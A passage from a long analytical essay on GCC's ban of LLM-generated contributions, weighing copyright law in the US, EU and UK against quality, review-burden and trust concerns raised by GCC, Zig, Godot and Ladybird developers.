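The Office therefore found that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* recounts the Office's example, an AI image of a cat in a robe. The prompt specified some of what appeared in the picture, but the system filled in details the prompt left out, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and a human hand that appeared for no obvious reason.

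The same reasoning applies to code. Suppose a developer asks an LLM for a function that finds duplicate names in a compiler's symbol table. The request describes what the function must do, which is an idea. The LLM generates the function's structure, variable names, order of checks and comments. Some of those details follow from the task, and copyright wouldn't protect them whoever wrote them. The rest are the expressive part of the function, and the developer didn't create them.

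The Copyright Alliance notes that the Copyright Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes the legal result. A developer who prompts an LLM twelve times and keeps the best version of a function has exercised judgement in choosing it, but still hasn't written it.

This annoys programmers who work carefully with LLMs. A commenter on Hacker News complained that copyright lawyers dismiss reviewing and refining AI code as "adoption", while programmers insist on that work to keep bad code out of a project. Another replied that a literary editor reviews and refines a manuscript without gaining any rights in the book. By that analogy, the LLM is the author and the developer is its editor, so nobody owns the code, because an LLM can't legally be an author.

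The analogy works for reviewing but not for all editing. The Office accepts that people can own their creative arrangements and modifications of AI output, and that using AI merely as an aid doesn't remove a work's protection. If an LLM writes 80 lines and a developer substantially rewrites 40 of them, the developer probably owns what they added to those 40, but no one owns the other 40. GCC would refuse all 80 because the patch derives from LLM output, so its rule excludes some code that US law would protect.

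The Office's approach also counts against Damian's claim about whole projects. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the report, copyright does not extend to works "or portions of works" in which a human had too little control over the expression. If the Office separates the protected portions of a work from the unprotected ones, an unprotected portion doesn't remove protection from the rest. This is much closer to Tom's claim about parts of GHC.

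US courts can disagree with the Office's report, and its finding on prompts explicitly depends on current technology. A future tool might let programmers control the wording of code through prompts closely enough to count as its authors. However, LLM development has mostly moved in the opposite direction, with people giving shorter instructions and the systems making more of the decisions.

### The Supreme Court and Thaler's picture

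The best-known US case on AI authorship is about an image rather than code. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image made by a system he had built called the Creativity Machine. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal because the work had no human author.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), the US Solicitor General had urged the Court to turn the case down, while people on both sides of the debate had asked it to clarify the law on works that are substantially AI-generated. The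 Court left the appeals court's ruling in place and did not decide the issue itself, so reports that it has ruled AI works uncopyrightable overstate what happened.

The facts of the case also limit what it means for GCC. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* says Thaler prompted the system but did not edit the image. A version of the same article on Mondaq reports that Thaler told its authors he had done neither. On either account, nobody claimed to have edited the image after the machine made it. A court could fully agree with the appeals ruling and still find that a developer owns an AI-written patch they had rewritten.

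Damian cited the Supreme Court's decision to support the theority that a whole project could lose its copyright if a significant share of it were AI-written. The decision gives that theory almost no support, because Thaler's picture had no human-made part that could have lost protection. Tom cited Thaler's case for a narrower point, that people can't claim to own code they generated and left unmodified. His point fits the ruling well, although a developer's prompts might be more detailed than anything Thaler gave his machine.

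In the United States, purely generated code very probably has no copyright, and an appeals court and the Copyright Office agree on why. The law is still unsettled on how much human work a generated patch needs before someone owns its copyright. That is the harder problem for GCC, because contributors who care about the project are the most likely to have worked on their generated patches.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

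People copy and distribute GCC worldwide, so an American answer settles only part of the question. Christopher Albert, the contributor who had signed as Chris, posted the GCC mailing list's fullest survey of other countries' rules. He was defending his own AI-assisted patches.

Albert summarised the European Union's test as the "author's own intellectual creation", which means that a human author must have made free and creative choices. He cited three judgments that the EU's Court of Justice issued between 2009 and 2019: Infopaq, about short extracts from newspaper articles; Painer, about a portrait photograph; and Cofemel, about clothing designs. None concerned AI output. The test seems to lead to roughly the American result. If the LLM made the choices, there is no human intellectual creation, but if a developer made some of them, the developer may own that part. Albert added that the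 EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't change this, because it regulates AI systems and transparency and doesn't address authorship.

The United Kingdom has a very different rule for computer-generated works, which its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines as works with no human author. As Albert pointed out, section 9(3) of the Act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating such a work as its author. If section 9(3) covers LLM code, the code has an owner in the UK even when no human wrote any of it.

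It is less clear who that owner would be. A contributor who chose the task, supplied the GCC source files and ran the LLM has a good claim to have made the arrangements. The company that built the LLM has a claim too. In 2006, in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, the High Court held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images in a pool video game. The case shows that the person using a program isn't always the author of its output, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an LLM user contributes far more to a patch than a player does to a game's graphics.

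Damian had a similar worry about GHC, that AI companies might one day claim to own whatever their models generated. The large companies' terms of use make this unlikely, because they generally give the user whatever rights the company has in the output. But a GCC maintainer would be relying on the terms of whichever service the contributor used.

The UK rule may not last. A government consultation that opened in December 2024 listed abolishing protection for computer-generated works as an option. Albert still cited section 9(3) as current law in April 2026. There is also a long-running dispute about whether a work without a human author can meet the originality requirement, since courts usually look for originality in an author's choices.

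The same unedited 100 lines could therefore be free for anyone to use in the United States, probably free in Germany, and somebody's property in Britain. This makes Wakely's first ground, "unclear", accurate, but his second, "not copyrightable", is too strong as a statement about every country where people use GCC. The contributor might also need to grant a licence for British users even though there is nothing to license for American ones. A project could handle this by having contributors license whatever rights they may have, without claiming that they have any.

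### Whether the law supports a blanket ban

Albert concluded from his survey that none of these legal systems supports a simple rule excluding all code with substantial AI involvement. He thought the more relevant question was whether a human had enough authorship of the final result and control over it. He is mostly right about the law. The Copyright Office decides case by case, the EU test depends on human choices, and the UK may protect code with no human author. None of them makes a patch unprotectable just because an LLM produced the first version.

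But Albert then proposed that GCC accept a patch if the contributor took full responsibility for it by reviewing it carefully, rewriting it where necessary, testing it and signing off on it. Of these steps, only rewriting has much bearing on authorship. A contributor could review, test and fully understand an LLM's patch without having written any of it, and in the United States the code would very probably still have no copyright owner. Albert's test is a good one for quality and accountability, but it would allow the kind of code that worried Wakely.

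If the policy matched copyright law exactly, maintainers would have to judge how much of the expression in each patch came from a person. They would find this at least as hard as applying the originality test in the Guix draft. For example, they would have to decide whether a change to a loop was creative or merely functional, a distinction on which courts often disagree. Refusing everything derived from an LLM excludes some code that GCC could own, but it means maintainers don't have to make these judgments.

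Better records would make a finer rule more practical. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) advises contributors to disclose which system they used, its version and how it helped, and to archive their prompts and notes as if these were part of the source code. The Conservancy is a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces the GPL, so it has experience of what GPL lawsuits require. With such a log, a contributor could show which parts of a patch they had written. Somebody would have to read the log if a dispute arose, but GCC wouldn't need to settle authorship before accepting each patch.

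GCC doesn't have such records for its earlier AI-assisted code. Albert admitted on the GCC mailing list that he had not publicly disclosed his use of AI tools because he feared reviewers would reject the patches. He had been more open with the reviewers in private, and he promised to add an "Assisted-by:" tag from then on. So GCC probably already contains some unlabeled code of doubtful ownership, and the ban can only limit how much more is added.

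Wakely's reply didn't dispute Albert's account of the three legal systems, but raised the separate risk that an LLM might reproduce code somebody else owns. His words "isn't only" suggest that he still held the ownership objection, though he didn't defend it further there. An informal email thread is poor evidence of what the working group later concluded, but it suggests that the lack of copyright wasn't the point Wakely most wanted to argue.

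### Mixing public-domain code into a GPL program

Another reply to the copyright argument is that LLM code has no owner, but that this does little harm. Programmers may put public-domain code in a GPL program, just as a publisher may print a Shakespeare sonnet in a new book. Anyone can copy the sonnet, but that doesn't give them the right to copy the rest of the book.

Several people made this point after GCC's announcement. A Hacker News commenter wrote that public-domain code does not taint the rest of a GPL codebase, whose owners can still enforce its licence. In the discussion of Borisov's report on Slashdot, a commenter posting as allo argued that the public-domain parts of GCC would be of little use without the GPL parts, so anyone who wanted to use them would have to follow the GPL anyway.

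GCC's history supports allo's argument. In the late 1980s the computer company NeXT wrote a front end that let GCC compile Objective-C, and wanted to keep its source closed. Stallman has described how the FSF objected and NeXT released the code. NeXT owned the front end, so the FSF had no copyright in it. The FSF's power came from the rest of GCC, without which the front end was useless. An LLM-written front end that nobody owned would depend on the rest of GCC in the same way.

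How well this argument works depends on how much of a program is unowned. The table compares two hypothetical GPL programs of 10,000 lines each, one with 100 lines written by an LLM and the other with 9,000. In both, nobody edited the LLM-written lines, those lines have no copyright in any country, and copyright protects all the human-written lines.

| | 100 LLM lines | 9,000 LLM lines |
|---|---|---|
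| Lines that people wrote | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| A company ships the whole program and withholds the source | It infringes copyright | It infringes copyright |
| A company copies only the LLM lines | The GPL cannot stop it | The GPL cannot stop it |
| What it gets by doing so | Perhaps two or three functions | Most of the program |
| Human-written lines it must replace to escape the GPL | 9,900 | 1,000 |

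If an LLM wrote only 100 lines, the project loses almost no protection. A company that wants a closed version still has to rewrite the other 99 percent of the program, which is hardly easier than starting again. It can copy the 100 lines without following the GPL, but they probably call other functions in the program and won't do much without them.

With 9,000 LLM-written lines, the GPL still applies to the program as a whole, and the public-domain code still hasn't tainted the rest, as the Hacker News commenter says. But a company can now keep those 9,000 lines and rewrite only the other 1,000, about a tenth of the work it would have faced before. It could even have an LLM write the replacements, provided they don't copy or adapt the originals. The licence would therefore offer little practical protection.

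The line count is only a rough guide, because some lines are harder to replace than others. A company may find the 1,000 human-written lines very hard to reproduce if they contain the central algorithm, but it could replace them in an afternoon if they only read settings and print error messages. Maintainers who wanted to protect the GPL while accepting LLM code would do best to write the core themselves and let LLMs write the less central parts. They might do the same if they were worried about bugs.

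The people behind the 9,000-line program may have some protection beyond their own 1,000 lines. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes Copyright Office guidance that lets people claim copyright in how they creatively selected and arranged AI-generated material. A developer who decided which generated functions to keep and how to fit them together might own that arrangement. This would help against a company that copied the program's whole structure, but not against one that took single functions and arranged them differently.

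On Slashdot, a commenter posting as Junta doubted that companies would try to argue that code with some LLM content loses the GPL's protection, because they use LLMs heavily for their own products and the same argument would do far more damage to proprietary code. That gives the software industry a reason not to lobby for such a rule, but a single company facing a GPL lawsuit would probably use any defence it had. Companies that keep their source secret also depend less on copyright. LPAR's blog post argues that they could accept having no copyright in LLM output because they would rather keep all their source private anyway.

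In the blog post, LPAR argues that unlabelled LLM code is much more dangerous than labelled code. The post responds to a report that the Linux kernel will stop requiring "Assisted-by:" lines in its change history. Under the Copyright Office's guidance, applicants for registration must say which parts of a work are AI-generated. LPAR argues that if nobody can identify those parts, nobody can claim copyright in the kernel in the United States, and companies will be free to make it proprietary.

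This conclusion goes too far. Code has copyright from the moment someone writes it, with or without registration, and nobody could plausibly say that an LLM wrote the kernel code of the 1990s. But for American works the owner generally has to register before suing, and unlabelled LLM code would make both the registration and the lawsuit harder. In the 9,000-line example, a project with good labels could identify its 1,000 protected lines at once, while one without labels might spend months arguing about which lines those were. This makes GCC's disclosure rule useful even for patches too short to matter individually.

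### What GCC itself could lose

GCC is much closer to the 100-line case than to the 9,000-line case. People have written millions of lines of it over nearly four decades. Even a thousand accepted LLM patches the size of the 123-line patch from December 2025 would total only 123,000 lines. A company that wanted a closed version of GCC would still have to replace nearly all the human-written code.

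Free-software developers also tend to care most about that kind of wholesale copying. A commenter at LWN (2026) described the GPL as mostly a political tool and wrote that Linux developers mind if someone takes the whole kernel, but not if the FreeBSD project uses one of their drivers as a source for a better one. The commenter added that most kernel code is useless in any other context. Much of GCC is similar, because its optimisations work on internal data structures that other compilers don't share.

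Many LLM patches to GCC would also contain some protected code, because developers usually give the LLM part of the existing source and ask it for a change. Jerry D (2026), who had started the mailing-list thread, argued that everything an LLM produces from a prompt containing GCC's code is "derived from" that code. The Software Freedom Conservancy similarly advises that anyone who makes a patch by pointing an LLM at a GPL codebase must license the patch under the GPL, because of both copyright and the licence's contractual terms.

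Jerry D's claim is too broad as a statement of copyright law. If an LLM rewrites a 60-line function and 45 of the old lines are still recognisable, copyright still protects the human expression in those 45. The Copyright Office allows for this, accepting that a human-authored work can remain perceptible in AI output. But if the LLM reads the function and writes a completely new one, the prompt doesn't make anyone the author of the new function. The contract argument might cover the new function for the contributor, but it is much less clear that it would bind a stranger who later copies only the unowned lines.

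The Conservancy also advises people not to jump to conclusions about whether LLMs "ruin copyleft", the requirement in licences like the GPL that modified versions stay free. It recommends using copyleft licences for LLM-assisted work while the courts work out the law. Because the Conservancy enforces the GPL, it would have good reason to warn people if it thought a modest amount of LLM code would destroy the licence. But it also supports projects that refuse all LLM contributions, mainly because of ethical objections and the work of evaluating patches.

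The risk to GCC is greatest when someone adds a large, separate component. Suppose a chip company uses an LLM to write a 40,000-line back end, the part of a compiler that produces instructions for a particular processor. Almost all of that code might have no copyright. A rival could then adapt the back end to a closed compiler without publishing any source code, and the FSF would have no copyright to enforce unless the rival also took some of the human-written code. Adapting the back end would take substantial work, but much less than writing a new one.

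GCC's ban prevents this, but it also keeps out a 100-line bug fix that would barely weaken the GPL's protection. If the ownership of LLM code were the project's only concern, it could instead limit the share of LLM-written code in each component. Someone would have to track that share, and contributors would have to be honest about how they wrote their patches, as they must under the ban.

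## The quality reason, and the projects Developpez grouped with GCC

A cap on the amount of LLM code in each component might protect the GPL, but it wouldn't stop people from sending bad patches, which worry many of the free-software projects that ban AI code. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) collects the AI rules of 209 projects. Of those that prohibit AI contributions, 33 (79 percent) gave code quality as a reason and 24 (57 percent) gave copyright.

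These figures imply about 42 banning projects, so at least 15 of them must have given both reasons. Robles and German chose projects for the variety of their views, so the percentages don't describe free software in general. Still, someone who knew only that GCC had banned AI code could reasonably guess that quality was a factor.

Compiler developers also have more reason than most to worry about bad code. A bug in GCC can put a fault into any program built with it, and that program's developers may spend days searching their own source for a mistake that isn't there. GCC's tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, so a reviewer has to check for the rest by reasoning about the code. If most LLM patches turned out to be bad, GCC's maintainers could avoid much of that work by rejecting them unread.

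A project would reject an incompetent person's slop with or without an AI policy, as lechynte.srht.site points out. But somebody has to read the patch first, so bad code is a much better reason for a ban when reviewers are short of time. "Poor quality", the reason Developpez.com gave for the whole trend, can therefore cover several different complaints.

### Bad code, review time and future maintainers

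Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to check a patch, and a good patch saves the project three hours of writing. If 100 LLM patches arrive and 10 are good, the maintainers spend 100 hours checking to save 30 hours of writing. If 50 are good, the same 100 hours of checking save 150. Checking the patches saves time overall only when more than a third of them are good. Maintainers could therefore refuse all LLM patches while agreeing that some are excellent, and they would have a reason to lift the ban once the share of good ones rose high enough.

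*[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* includes a similar calculation in its proposed rules for LLVM. It calls a contribution "extractive" if it takes more effort to review than it is worth, so even a correct patch can fail the test.

Very long patches show how this can happen. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request (a change proposed through a code-hosting site) to Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The submitter had generated it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and more than 80 developers then petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. The submitter was experienced and sat on Node.js's technical steering committee, but reviewers would still need a very long time to check 19,000 lines properly, even if every line were right.

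Reviewers also spend time on beginners' patches because some beginners become regular contributors. Correcting a beginner's patch often takes longer than it would take a maintainer to write the same change. If each beginner takes a net two hours of the project's time, and one in ten stays and later saves it 100 hours, then the project puts in 20 hours for every ten beginners and gets back 100. It gets back much less if the beginners paste the reviewer's comments into an LLM and send back the answer, because the patch improves but nobody learns how the program works. Some people do learn while using an LLM, but a reviewer can't easily tell which ones.

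Projects that care a lot about quality don't always ban AI code. Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects by their approach to generative AI and found a "quality-first" group separate from the prohibitionists. The quality-first projects mostly hold AI patches to their existing standards instead of designing special rules. This makes sense if bad code is the main worry, because a standard for good code already excludes it.

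A ban may also fail to save reviewers any time. The developers of the game engine Bevy voted to ban AI-generated contributions over concerns about quality, ethics and legal risk, and later dropped the ban. They had no trouble with new contributors who disclosed their AI use and sent bad code. The exhausting cases were patches that might have come from an LLM, because nobody could prove it either way and a wrong accusation could drive someone out of the community.

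### Zig and the bet on contributors

Of the three projects that Developpez.com grouped with GCC, Zig fits the "poor quality" label best. Its developers also make a compiler, and its president, Andrew Kelley, criticized AI-generated contributions the most harshly. TechSpot reports that he called them "invariably garbage" on a podcast by the software company JetBrains. He added that they could have "negative value" because they took up the team's limited review time.

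Kelley was making two complaints, and the second depends on how busy Zig's reviewers are. Slashdot's *Zig Bans AI Code Contributions Because They're 'Invariably Garbage'* (2026), quoting Business Insider, reports that Zig had 200 open pull requests when he recorded the interview, more than its reviewers could handle. Kelley also called mentorship part of Zig's mission. He said that its contributors were all trying to get better at programming, and that people who sent AI pull requests weren't helping with that.

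Loris Cro, the Zig Software Foundation's vice-president of community, had already given a fuller explanation in April. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) describes pull requests so full of things the LLM had made up that they wouldn't compile, and first-time contributors who sent 10,000 lines. Others claimed not to have used an LLM and sent patches that looked fine, but when reviewers asked questions, it became clear that these contributors were passing them to a chatbot and repeating its mistakes.

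Cro was more careful than Kelley. He described this as the "overwhelming majority" of the LLM contributions Zig had received, and called it a misuse of the tool that didn't represent everything AI could do. So Zig's staff disagree a little on whether the code is always bad.

Cro's main argument is that most of what a contributor gives a project comes later, once the team trusts them. Zig's developers therefore help newcomers improve imperfect patches, even though the project receives more pull requests than it can review and could accept only the nearly perfect ones. Cro compares this to poker, where people say that you play the person, not the cards. One of his examples is Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography library he considers invaluable.

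Cro thinks it would be irrational for Zig to bet on LLM users while many other people are waiting for a review. He accepts that an LLM user could in theory be a valid contributor. His argument is about the odds, and could change if LLM users turned out to stay and learn as often as other contributors.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) made a stronger version of the argument, writing that even if an LLM helped someone submit a perfect pull request, the time spent reviewing it would do nothing to give Zig new trusted contributors. He also mentioned the idea that if an LLM wrote most of a patch, a maintainer might as well ask their own LLM to solve the problem.

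Both versions of the argument are strongest when the contributor is a stranger. If someone has contributed good work for years, the project's mentoring has already succeeded, and an LLM-written patch from them doesn't waste it. Zig bans those patches too. Exceptions for trusted people might be unpleasant to administer, but Cro's poker argument doesn't by itself justify including them in the ban.

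The wording of the ban also suggests that Zig wants more than good code. Zig's *Code of Conduct*, which gives no reason for the rule, forbids using LLMs to correct spelling, translate comments, brainstorm or find bugs. It also forbids talking about chatbots in the project's official spaces. Leaving a comment misspelled doesn't make the compiler better, and a real bug is worth fixing however someone found it. *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), a post on a GNOME blog about another project's policy, argues that refusing such reports makes the software worse. These parts of Zig's rule are much easier to understand as a way to keep its conversations between people.

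"Poor quality" is therefore a fair description of what Zig's leaders complain about, but it leaves out a reason they consider at least as important. Most of Cro's argument would still apply if LLMs wrote flawless Zig code, although Kelley's first complaint would not.

### Bun's faster version of Zig

In April 2026, a large Zig user provided what looked like a good test of the ban. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was then written mostly in Zig. Anthropic had bought it in December 2025, and Bun's developers relied heavily on AI. They announced that their fork (modified copy) of Zig could now compile Bun four times as fast. According to Willison, they said they had no plans to offer the change to Zig because of its strict ban on LLM-authored contributions.

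When users raised the matter on a Zig forum, a core developer posting as mlugg replied that AI was "entirely besides the point". In *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, mlugg gave technical reasons for not wanting the change.

One of them concerns semantic analysis, the stage where a compiler works out what each part of a program means and whether it makes sense. Bun's fork did this on several processor cores at once. In older versions of Zig, the result could depend on the order in which the compiler looked at the types in a program. With one core that order is always the same, so the same source always gives the same result. With several cores it can vary, and a program that compiled a minute ago may fail with a meaningless error although nobody has changed it. Zig's developers had long planned to add parallel analysis and had begun to change the language to make it safe, but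 Bun's fork didn't include those changes.

Bun had also split up the work of LLVM, which Zig can use to turn the analysed program into machine code. mlugg thought this was the wrong way to speed up compilation, because LLVM remained the bottleneck. Bun still took 20 seconds to compile, which mlugg considered far too long to wait after every edit. Zig's own code generator had already cut the time to build the Zig compiler from two minutes to 31 seconds, roughly the same fourfold gain. With incremental compilation, which redoes only the parts affected by an edit, each rebuild took less than 0.4 seconds.

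Those timings are for the Zig compiler, so they don't prove that Bun could have had the same gains. But someone later took the last version of Bun before its developers rewrote it in Rust, and made it build with the current version of Zig. The announcement of that project, *Buz*, reports incremental builds of under a second after minor patches to Zig, which supports mlugg's claim.

mlugg had a further objection for the finished programs that people ship to users. Bun's fork divided functions among separate LLVM units almost at random, and LLVM then couldn't optimise across the divisions. Another forum user pointed out that LLVM has a technique for recovering some of the lost optimisation. In *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, mlugg accepted that the matter was more complicated than the first explanation had suggested.

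So the ban probably didn't deprive Zig of this improvement. Zig's developer mlugg objected to the design of the code, and those objections would still apply if a person had typed every line, so reviewers would very likely have rejected it anyway. However, Bun's developers gave the ban as their reason for not offering the code, and a forum user was right that no amount of checking or editing would have made the patch welcome under Zig's rules.

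The case also shows that a quality problem in a compiler can be hard to see. Bun's developers had code that worked for them and ran four times faster, but mlugg knew the language's planned direction and how a change that helped one program might hurt others. GCC's reviewers need the same kind of knowledge about a much older and larger compiler.

Bun's move to Rust isn't good evidence that Zig's ban drove it away, either. In the passage Willison quotes, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner explained that he was tired of worrying about crashes and said he didn't blame Zig for them.

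### Godot's reviewers

Godot's complaint is mostly about review. In its 2026 announcement, the Godot Foundation wrote that pull requests, particularly from newcomers, had overwhelmed it for several years. It already had too few qualified reviewers, a problem "that we successfully ignored". AI then made pull requests easier to produce, so more arrived. Each still took as much work to review, and the number of reviewers stayed the same.

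Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, had complained in February that AI slop was "draining and demoralizing". PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* (2026) reports that the only viable solution he could think of was more money to pay maintainers. That would help only with the time needed to deal with the submitted code, not with its quality.

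The Foundation's explanation of why the work is demoralising resembles Cro's. Review is tedious, but volunteers find it rewarding when their comments teach a person who may one day review other people's code. If the comments go to a machine, they have much less reason to volunteer their time. The Foundation added that LLMs can't learn from specific feedback. Projects can partly work around this by writing their advice in an instruction file that coding tools read, as Yang and colleagues found some doing, but such a file doesn't give Godot another reviewer.

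The rules Godot announced closely follow these concerns. People with three or fewer merged pull requests need a maintainer's permission before submitting a new feature or a major restructuring, even one written entirely by hand. The Foundation wants them to start with bug fixes and documentation, and to get to know the maintainers. This restriction would be hard to explain if bad AI code were the only problem.

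Godot is also banning autonomous AI agents, "vibe coding", and substantial pieces of AI-generated code. Contributors may use AI for menial jobs such as code completion if they disclose it. They may not use it to write messages to maintainers, but they may use it to translate messages they wrote themselves.

Quality does matter to Godot. The Foundation wants barriers to "low-effort slop" and doesn't trust heavy AI users to understand their code well enough to fix it. Verschelde said in June that maintainers "mechanically trust it less" when a contributor discloses AI use, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). But the announcement uses the phrase "code quality" only when explaining that so many pull requests are waiting because Godot's maintainers are careful about what they accept.

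Developpez.com wasn't the only outlet to put quality first. Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI-Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026) says in its opening summary that the policies will protect code quality and human collaboration, and its highlights also mention reviewer workload. But a user on Godot's forum wrote in *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* that the quality of LLM code was "not a major reason". That probably goes a bit too far, because reviewers would have less trouble with the extra pull requests if most of them were good. Godot already had too few reviewers, and poor-quality code makes the shortage worse.

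### Ladybird's closed door

Ladybird doesn't belong on a list of projects that have banned AI code. On 5 June 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, announced that the project would no longer accept pull requests from the public. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) wrote that the team used AI tools every day and that "whether code was typed by hand is beside the point." He cared about who would be responsible for the code once it was in the browser.

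AI did play a part in the decision, as Developpez.com had recognised in its own article on Ladybird. For decades, Kling explained, open-source projects learned whom to trust by looking at people's work. A large patch took a lot of effort, and somebody who made that effort was probably acting in good faith. Now that people can use AI to produce an impressive patch with little effort, a patch's size and polish reveal much less about the person who sent it.

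This is particularly dangerous for a browser, which handles untrusted material from the whole internet. An attacker needs only one well-disguised vulnerability. Kling noted that patient, well-funded attackers had already earned the trust of open-source maintainers to abuse it. In the best-known case, discovered in 2024, a contributor spent more than two years gaining control of XZ, a file-compression project, and then hid a back door in it. AI could help an attacker appear trustworthy much faster.

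Kling's reason is nearly the opposite of "poor quality". AI patches can look good, so he can no longer treat a good patch as a sign of effort and skill when deciding whom to trust. If AI patches were obviously bad, he still could. Better tools therefore weaken Kelley's complaint about garbage but strengthen Kling's worry about trust.

Ladybird's own use of AI supports this reading, since a project that thought AI code was simply bad wouldn't have put so much of it into its browser. Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests* quotes a February post about moving the browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. The post's author used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate the code, guiding them with hundreds of small prompts, and required the new version to produce exactly the same output as the old one. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines.

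The table shows how the four projects would treat the same submissions. It assumes that every patch is correct and that the bug is real, so poor quality is not a reason to refuse any of them.

| Submission | GCC | Zig | Godot | Ladybird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-line LLM-written fix from a stranger | Declines it | Refuses it | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| The same fix from one of the project's maintainers | Declines it | Refuses it | Refuses it | May accept it |
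| A 100-line hand-written fix from a stranger | Reviews it | Reviews it | Reviews it | Refuses it |
| A large hand-written feature from a stranger | Reviews it | Reviews it | Requires permission first | Refuses it |
| A hand-written report of a bug that an LLM found | Permits it | Refuses it | No specific rule announced | Welcomes clear bug reports |

Ladybird, Zig, Godot and GCC all refuse an LLM-written fix from a stranger, but their rules otherwise differ. Ladybird's rule depends on who submits the code, and Zig's depends on whether anyone used an LLM at all. Godot combines limits on AI with limits on newcomers. GCC's rule mostly concerns the text that ends up in the compiler, and only GCC's has a threshold that comes from copyright.

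### Quality in GCC's own debate

GCC's developers did discuss quality. On 17 April, after Christopher Albert had defended his AI-assisted patches on the mailing list, Richard Biener replied that he agreed "to some extent" but worried that the quality of the code might degrade, because large areas of GCC are understood by few people and LLMs are "so convincing in their hallucinations".

Suppose someone uses an LLM to fix a bug in the part of GCC that produces code for an old processor. The LLM's explanation relies on a rule about the processor that sounds right but doesn't exist. In a part of the compiler that many people work on, a reviewer would notice the mistake at once. But the person who understood this code left ten years ago, so the reviewer can only check whether the explanation seems reasonable. The contributor has run all the tests on an ordinary PC, where GCC never uses this code.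 The reviewer accepts the patch, and a year later somebody's program gives wrong answers.

The argument that bad LLM patches are hard to recognise is better than the claim that they are "invariably garbage", because it holds even if most LLM patches are good. GCC is also more exposed to this problem than a young project whose original authors can still answer questions.

Biener qualified this himself, writing that the problem was unmaintained code and any contribution to it, not really LLMs as such. A confident human could mislead a reviewer in the same way. But LLMs let many more people write confident explanations of code they don't understand, so they probably make the problem more common.

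Biener's message did not call for a ban either. He asked contributors to disclose AI use with "Assisted-by:" lines, and said it was very difficult to trust people without a track record to follow a loose policy in the right spirit. That suggests closer checks on newcomers and on neglected parts of the compiler, but the rule GCC adopted in July makes no such distinction.

Albert, who wanted GCC to accept AI-assisted work, also took the quality problem seriously. He agreed with Biener about disclosure and mentioned that one of his own projects had received automatically generated contributions that were "completely useless". He suggested some kind of automatic screening if GCC began to receive many of them. Nobody in the exchange described GCC receiving large numbers of bad AI patches, as Zig and Godot had.

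Andrea Pinski was much less accommodating, and replied that Albert's patches should have been rejected in the first place and should be rejected now because he hadn't disclosed how he made them. Pinski was shocked that people were trying to use AI for GCC patches when OpenJDK, the project behind the free version of Java, rejected such patches.

Of Pinski's stated reasons, only the safety concern has much to do with whether the code works. Albert had written that some projects refuse AI work because they fear a flood of unqualified code. Pinski answered that this wasn't true of OpenJDK, and pointed to its concerns about safety, security and intellectual property. Pinski also objected that LLMs are closed off to many people, harm the environment, and take in unknown material and produce a mixture that may infringe copyright.

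Willy Tarreau, who posts at LWN as wtarreau, raised a different concern from outside GCC. He asked who would answer bug reports about AI-written code in three years. According to lechynte.srht.site, he also said that reviewing an AI-produced fix can take almost as long as writing one, because a maintainer has to understand it fully before taking responsibility for it.

Tarreau's question matters even when the code is good, because good code breaks when the code around it changes, and then somebody has to work out what the author intended. Volunteers who write patches by hand disappear too, but they must have understood their code at some point and may have explained it in the review. If a stranger pasted the patch from an LLM, perhaps nobody ever understood it.

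GCC's rule that submitters must understand their changes addresses part of this problem, but it can't ensure that a volunteer stays for three years. Tarreau's argument gives GCC a good reason to reject a large patch from an anonymous contributor who can't explain it, but much less reason to reject patches from Albert, who had sent his under his own name and worked through them with the reviewers.

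## The objection that human-written code raises legal questions too

A contributor such as Albert can vouch for the quality of an AI-assisted patch without having the right to submit it. Commenters on the report of the ban by OpenNET (2026), a Russian free-software news site, objected that human-written code has the same problem. People also paste protected code or retype it from partial memory. If GCC accepts that risk from people, it seems odd to refuse LLM code because of it.

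In the Slashdot discussion of Borisov's report, one reader argued that the test for infringement should be whether the code is the same as their own, regardless of whether an LLM or a human wrote it. But copyright only forbids copying, so if two people independently write the same function, neither infringes the other's copyright. In the United States, a rights holder normally has to show both that the other side had access to the original and that the two versions are similar. A human contributor can often say truthfully that they never saw the original. Another Slashdot reader pointed out that the same can't be said of an LLM. If the original was on a public website before the LLM was trained, access will usually be easy to show.

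So the same law covers both kinds of code, but someone who submits LLM output has a weaker defence.

### Copying by people

Oracle's lawsuit against Google over Java is the best example for the Opennet commenters. In 2012 a jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright by including a nine-line function, rangeCheck, in Android. Joshua Bloch had written the function at Sun Microsystems, which Oracle later bought, and then put a nearly identical one into code he wrote at Google. He testified that he didn't recall copying it but thought he likely had. No AI was involved, and nine lines is well under GNU's 15-line threshold.

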